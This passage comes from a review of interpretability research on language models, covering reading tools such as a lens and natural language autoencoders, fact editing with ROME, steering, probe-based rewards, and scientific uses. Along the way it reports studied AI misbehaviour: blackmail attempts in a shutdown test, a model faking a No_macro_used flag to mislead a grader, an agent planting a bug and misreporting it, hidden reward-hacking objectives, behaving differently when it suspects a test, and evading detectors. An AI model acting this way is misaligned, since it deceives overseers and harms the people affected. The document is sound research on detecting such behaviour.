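Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find many parallels. For example, the contents of the J-space are reportable, limited in number and available to many different computations. They also point out that the brain sustains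 its workspace through recurrent activity, which the model largely lacks, and that the model has no body and no enduring memory of past episodes. In their first draft, they objected that information enters the human workspace in an all-or-none way, which nobody had shown for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model mixtures of two country names and found that its later layers settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still think it unclear whether the J-space has limits like those of the human workspace.

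The experiments matter for safety whether or not the comparison with consciousness holds. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% it wrote that the scenario was a test. The lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test. The 13 attempts don't show how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real office, since removing these directions may not have the same effect as convincing it that the emails are real.

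In the model built by Marks and colleagues, the lens's top 25 words regularly included "reward" and "bias", even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the lists for a comparison model without the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

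Another experiment shows that such words can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared even on an ordinary coding request. But the same words appeared in an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on documents about such cheating and had not yet learned to cheat. The words may therefore reflect the text a model was trained on as well as what it is disposed to do.

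### Turning activations into sentences

The lens would list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. The second tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the residual stream from one position and layer and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

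An NLA needs no examples labelled with the right answer, so its descriptions can include things that nobody thought to ask about. But its reward does not require a description to be true, or even readable. To make the text readable, researchers first train both copies on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it read various passages. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much these guesses matter by starting an NLA from entirely implausible statements instead. That NLA learned to reconstruct activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the description is true.

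In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the errors by comparing descriptions with the text the model had been reading. They tested four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For example, when a sentence stated a musician's real name, one NLA gave several wrong names. This measure may overstate the errors somewhat, because a correct claim about the model's own reasoning could have no support in the text.

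Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a substantial rate of false claims in their NLAs for Claude, and this rate stayed roughly level during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, the proportion of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved.

The descriptions still contain a good deal of information. Given only a description from one of the released NLAs, another language model picked the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring positions. They therefore look for repeated themes and independent confirmation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false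 claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded claims it could verify. When they gave this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents audit the model built by Marks and colleagues. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected those quirks.

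This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a hidden motive without access to the documents that caused it. But the success rate was modest, and the test covered only one small model with one planted fault. The NLA began as a copy of that model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents, although they were not in its own training text. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the Oxford study almost immediately, in which case the NLA gave no further help.

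### Reading compared with reverse engineering

Both tools read what a model represents, which is only part of explaining how it works. The lens can show that a model represents "spider," and a swap can show that the answer depends on that representation. Neither identifies the neurons and attention heads that compute the answer, 8, from "spider." A swap is an intervention, so its result counts as mechanistic evidence by Barez and colleagues' standard, but it is not reverse engineering.

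Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are further from reverse engineering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. The verbalizer might also add its own inferences. The researchers can test a description by editing it and adding the resulting change to the model's activations. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description of a line break in a poem, the poem's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the model was planning the rhyme, but it doesn't explain how the model plans. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title.

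An investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how reading a model's internal states can lead to an explanation of a mechanism. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question. When it gave its answer, the model attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the calculator's.

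### Assessments before release

That investigation was part of Anthropic's safety assessment of Opus 4.6 before its release. Developers publish the results of such assessments in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 already included experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure with sparse autoencoders. Researchers start with transcripts of worrying behaviour, look for the important features active in them, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about things like syntax.

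The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, gives one example. During training, the model received a programming task that prohibited macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script setting a variable called No_macro_used to True. NLA descriptions referred to a grader and to the line as a way of misleading it, though the model had written nothing about either idea. A person reading the script could already see the macro and the false statement, so the NLA mainly helped explain the problem by suggesting a likely reason for it.

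Explanations are most convincing when researchers can check them against something other than the model's activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions of one such conversation repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

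Problems that leave no trace in the text are harder to verify. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs helped researchers find cases where Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. NLA descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although it never said so in the destructive-actions test. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%.

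The researchers cannot observe what a model believes, so they checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. It generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. The percentages themselves are less informative, because a transcript counted as suspicious if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would count as suspicious by chance. The measure can also undercount suspicion. In the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly.

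### From diagnosis to repair

Finding the cause of a fault sometimes suggests how to fix it. For example, once researchers know that mismatched training examples make a model switch languages, developers can correct the examples without editing the mechanism itself.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a fix that depends more directly on their account of the model. If a model reasons silently with words it is disposed to say, teaching it to talk about honesty when asked should also make it more honest when nobody asks. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only to give a principled reflection. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. A grader scored each summary from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for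 presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training.

When the researchers removed the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose again to 0.22. Removing them from the model without this training made no difference. In a second test, in which the model was instructed to deceive users, training reduced the average score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such directions undid only part of the improvement. The experiment gives good evidence about how the training worked, at least in the first test. It doesn't show whether this training works better than training a model directly on honest answers, which requires no theory of the model's internals.

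### Comparisons with simpler methods

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe trained directly on the model's activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that used a small number of sparse autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team concluded that it should give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

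The result is evidence against using sparse autoencoders where a probe will do, but not against examining activations, since a probe does that too. In the experiment with the two years, according to Barez and colleagues, linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether the model's hidden behaviour had been triggered. But a researcher has to specify in advance what a probe should detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian, and point out that auditors often start with only a vague idea of what went wrong.

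Reading the transcript is a harder baseline to beat. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Bazzani and Mossing cite, tested whether various tools for reading activations help predict how changing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the tools, including NLAs, improved on the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

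In their own experiments, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, either an essay or NLA descriptions of its own activations while reading the essay, and asked it to identify the writer's native language. They ran similar tests for the age of blog authors and the period of old books. With almost every wording of the questions, Qwen's answers were more accurate when based on the descriptions, so its activations contained information that was missing from its answers to direct questions about the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add with a more capable model.

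### Whether inspection can rule out deception

Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers should not expect these methods to give high confidence that an advanced model is honest. The tools make errors and leave much of a model unexplained, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He thinks behavioural tests cannot provide such confidence either, and recommends using both as part of a larger set of safeguards. Two checks that each miss a fifth of problems will together miss only 4% if they fail independently, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same problems. Internal analysis is valuable alongside behavioural tests because it is likely to fail in different cases.

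A complete explanation of a model could in principle rule out deception, but nobody has one for a large language model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence first among the risks of interpretability. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no mechanism for deception. Suppose the team had thought there was a 10% chance of such a mechanism, equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that its search would certainly have detected one in the part it examined. The chance is now 0.07/0.97, or about 7%, so the search has removed less than a third of the risk. Barez and colleagues want teams to specify what they examined, for example by reporting that they found no such mechanism among the connections with the highest attribution scores.

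Even a detailed explanation can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition. One team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023. A second argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found in 2025 that both were incomplete.

They list three other kinds of risk. A method that worked in the laboratory may fail unnoticed in use, because real inputs differ from the ones researchers tested. People can misuse the same knowledge, such as by editing false information into a model. Finally, interpretability takes money and researchers away from other safety work. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a large investment in it first estimate how much more the same resources would improve safety if used elsewhere.

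## What has it contributed to performance and to science?

Engineers usually reverse engineer old software to repair it, extend it or make it cheaper to run. Researchers have tried to use their knowledge of networks for the same purposes, and to learn about the subjects that networks model, such as chess and proteins. Several of these attempts have worked, but it is often less clear whether the successes depended on understanding the mechanism, or whether trying many changes and keeping the best would have done as well.

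### Rewriting a stored fact

The best-studied repair is changing a single fact in a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name with random noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the name, in layer 15 alone, recovered 8.7 of those points, and the neuron layers seemed to account for most of the recovery. (Zhang and Nanda later found that the peak in these layers appears with noise but not when researchers swap words.)

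Meng and colleagues concluded that neuron layers in the middle of the network work like a memory. When the model reads a name, the activations of a layer's neurons form a key, k, that identifies the subject. The layer's output weights, W, turn the key into a value, Wk, that contains facts about the subject. To change a fact, their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (u · k), where u = C⁻¹k

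Here v is the value that would produce the new answer, and v − Wk is the change needed in the layer's output. The added table is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank-one" means. C is a table that summarises the keys in a large sample of text, included to protect other facts. Another subject with key k′ receives a fraction (u · k′)/(u · k) of the change.

Suppose the edited subject's key is (1, 0) and another subject's key is (0.6, 0.8). Without C, u would equal k, and the other subject would receive 60% of the change. With C, if the sample contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times, u is (0.676, −0.432) and the other subject receives only 9% of the change, while the edited subject still gets exactly the new value.

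ROME finds k by averaging the neurons' activations over texts that end with the subject's name. It then uses gradients to search for v, an output that makes the model give the new answer while barely changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. They compared it with fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on the new fact. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the original prompt and on reworded ones. It also shows how often the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects whose answers should not have changed.

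| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| The same, with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Before any edit, the model was right about the similar subjects 78.1% of the time, so ROME did little damage there. But ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit changes the Space Needle's location, the model may still name it when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying memory, not as a practical way to maintain a model. Some edits also made the whole model collapse. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), two groups independently proposed a fix for this in 2024.

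### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that the tracing experiment had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a given layer and how well ROME edited the fact at that layer.

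Where tracing located a fact was almost unrelated to how well edits worked there. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there.

ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues got much the same result with other measures of success and other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help more. Tracing added at most about three percentage points, on an artificial task designed to resemble the tracing experiment.

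Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. If a later layer adds 5 to the logit for "Seattle", an edit to an earlier layer can add 10 to the logit for "Paris", so that "Paris" scores higher. Similarly, a programmer can correct a wrong value without changing the line that produced it. They leave open why this works so well, since later layers normally depend on the right input from earlier ones.

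Tracing still gave Meng and colleagues a general account of the mechanism that helped them design the edit. It drew attention to the neuron layers and to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. But the more specific finding about where each fact is stored did not show where to make the edit.

The result also weakens a common argument in the other direction, that a successful edit shows where in a model a behavior is located. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument on truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and had made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed direction to the output of those heads. The same method had much less effect when applied to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the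 best edit for each set of heads, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and about as well as editing all the heads. They then tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had stood out in the probing.

More precise localisation may still help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gave better edits than choosing layers by causal tracing, because the layer-based edits tended to disturb similar but unrelated facts. In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024), however, locating about a quarter of the facts in a dataset gave better overall results than locating all of them. This is consistent with related facts sharing a region, and is evidence against the idea that each edit needs its own search. Some researchers now skip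 the search, as in *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without any tracing.

Side effects on unrelated answers remain a problem. *KLOD* (2026) examines these answers after 3,000 edits and finds that most of the changed predictions do not switch to a word from the new fact, so the damage is not limited to the new fact appearing in the wrong places.

### Steering compared with asking

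Developers often want to change a model's general behaviour rather than one fact. In 2024, Anthropic used a method called steering on a version of Claude. It strengthened a sparse autoencoder's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in answers about other things. This showed that the feature affected the model's answers, but not that steering works better than asking the model to talk about the bridge.

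*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with two of Google's Gemma 2 models and lists of 500 concepts. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. In a separate test, each method had to detect the concept in passages, and its detection score is the chance that it ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it.

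| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activations on text without the concept from those on text with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the autoencoders on both tests. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so many of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary. Choosing features with labelled examples made the autoencoders much better at detection but no better at steering, which shows again that a part can track a concept without being a good place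 to control it.

Wu and colleagues say that poor labels were partly to blame. Their descriptions of the features came from an automatic system that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore matched features to the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, kept only the best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but still below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose, because the LoRA score was for the original concepts and prompting also did better with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for products.

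Strengthening an active feature may have no effect on the output. *Control Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem by training a second system to choose which feature to strengthen at each token.

Potts, who helped create AxBench, thinks researchers adopted sparse autoencoders before there was much evidence for them, largely because of the Golden Gate demonstration. He also thinks researchers turned against the tool too abruptly, since the evidence showed only that it was bad at certain jobs. The benchmark supports this narrower conclusion. Prompting has an unusual advantage in these tests because developers train such models to follow instructions. An instruction also doesn't help someone find out what a model is representing.

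### Internal signals as rewards

A more recent idea is to use a model's activations while training it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Rewards are easy to calculate when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but checking every factual claim in a long essay takes a lot of work. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes to check such claims and calculate the reward. Goodfire wants to replace "guess-and-check" in training with direct control.

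Researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, label the claims in answers written by the smaller Gemma 3 12B. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score its retractions and corrections, and training rewards the better ones.

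The complete system reduced hallucinations (false factual claims) by 58%. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from fixing claims, and 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made what the model wrote next more accurate. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to pick one.

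The most informative baseline is the original model with the same monitoring and its own corrections left in the text. It achieved a reduction of roughly 31% without reinforcement learning. So the probes helped with both monitoring and training, and monitoring alone provided about half the benefit. The probes also did better than Gemma's stated judgement. When the researchers generated 256 corrections of each claim and used the probes to pick one, they succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they asked Gemma to grade the corrections. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

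The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it did not improve by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the monitor caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model handled 42% of the caught claims badly. Gemini supplied the training labels and the final grades. If it consistently misjudged certain claims, the system could have learned the same errors without lowering its score, although the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

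This gain came from looking inside a model, but not from reverse engineering it. Prasad and colleagues do not identify the circuit that produces the information the probes read, and they say the mechanism behind the model's improvement remains elusive.

The method also carries a risk. *goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats a common warning that training a model against a detector eventually ruins the detector, because the model can learn to have the same "bad thoughts" in a form the detector misses. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes ranked corrections just as well on the trained model, so it had apparently not learned to evade them. Longer training might give a different result.

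A reward can also fail without any evasion. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports an experiment on a robot controller in which some sparse autoencoder features were associated with success. Choosing the actions that scored highest on these features greatly raised the internal reward, but the robot did not succeed more often.

### Effects on the design of models

Knowledge of mechanisms has influenced the design of some language models, to very different degrees. One example is state-space models, which process text while updating a memory of fixed size. This avoids the growing amount of computation that attention needs as text gets longer. Early versions were worse than transformers at language. In 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested them on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. The models did badly because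 they could not easily recall an earlier token or compare tokens. The researchers added operations for both, and the new design, called H3, came close to a transformer's performance. Gu and Dao used a similar test for its successor, Mamba, in 2023.

H3's link to mechanism is fairly direct, since its designers used the test to find what was missing and then built it. They drew on interpretability's description of what induction heads achieve but did not copy the circuit. Methods developed for transformers can also be tried on a different design, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) does by applying tracing and ROME to Mamba.

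Attention sinks are the clearest example of a diagnosis that led to a repair. A head's attention to all positions must add up to 100%, even when there is nothing useful to copy, so many heads attend to the first few tokens, whatever they are. Developers who tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens found that their models broke down once the first tokens were gone. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues recognised the cause and kept the first four tokens as well as the recent ones. Models could then process millions of tokens without breaking down or needing further training, but they still could not use information from the dropped text.

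Gated attention deals with the same behaviour during training. It multiplies a head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1, which lets the model switch off a head that has nothing to contribute. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba reported that this improved performance and reduced the average share of attention on the first token from about 47% to 5%. They found the best design by comparing some 30 variants of the attention layer, and only afterwards analysed why it worked.

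Researchers have also used the roles of attention heads to reduce the memory that models need. Some heads retrieve information from far back in the text, while others mostly use recent tokens and attention sinks. DuoAttention, a method published in 2024, keeps a full record of the text only for the retrieval heads, which cut the memory needed for long inputs by a factor of up to 2.55. The method depends on the distinction between the two kinds of head, but the researchers classified the heads with an automatic optimisation that measured how much the output changed when a head lost its distant tokens, without tracing any circuits.

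### Learning about the world from a model

A network trained on scientific data may have picked up regularities that nobody has noticed. Hu and colleagues warn that a mechanism found in such a network is only a hypothesis about the world, because the network may predict its data through a different process from the one that generated them. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers need new measurements or experiments that do not depend on the network.

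Chess allows a comparatively quick test of whether people can learn a network's concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and is stronger than any person. In a 2025 paper, Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept concepts that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, and all four did better on new positions after studying AlphaZero's moves.

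This is evidence that people can learn from a model's internal concepts. But the players' scores measured whether they found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games, and with four players some of the improvement could be due to practice or chance. The players also learned from examples of good moves, so they did not need to know how the network calculates them.

Reverse engineering models in biology has so far mostly recovered what biologists already knew. Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and found many features that match known parts of proteins, such as binding sites. One feature was active on a protein whose entry in a standard database did not mention the corresponding pattern. A second database listed it, which independently confirmed the model's prediction but meant that the fact was not new. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes,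 has features that match existing annotations of the boundaries of genes' coding segments and of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Such matches are a good check on the method and make it more reasonable to investigate the features that match nothing known.

In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente proposed a disease marker after studying a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not been using as a marker for Alzheimer's. They built a much simpler classifier from this information and reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients. The analysis of the model suggested what to measure, and the test on new patients did not rely on the original model's predictions.

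That is better evidence than a plausible feature label, but the same researchers proposed the marker and tested it. Fragment lengths can also depend on how a laboratory collects and stores blood. Other laboratories would need to handle samples from patients and healthy people in the same way, find the same difference, and show that it distinguishes Alzheimer's from other diseases that damage the brain.
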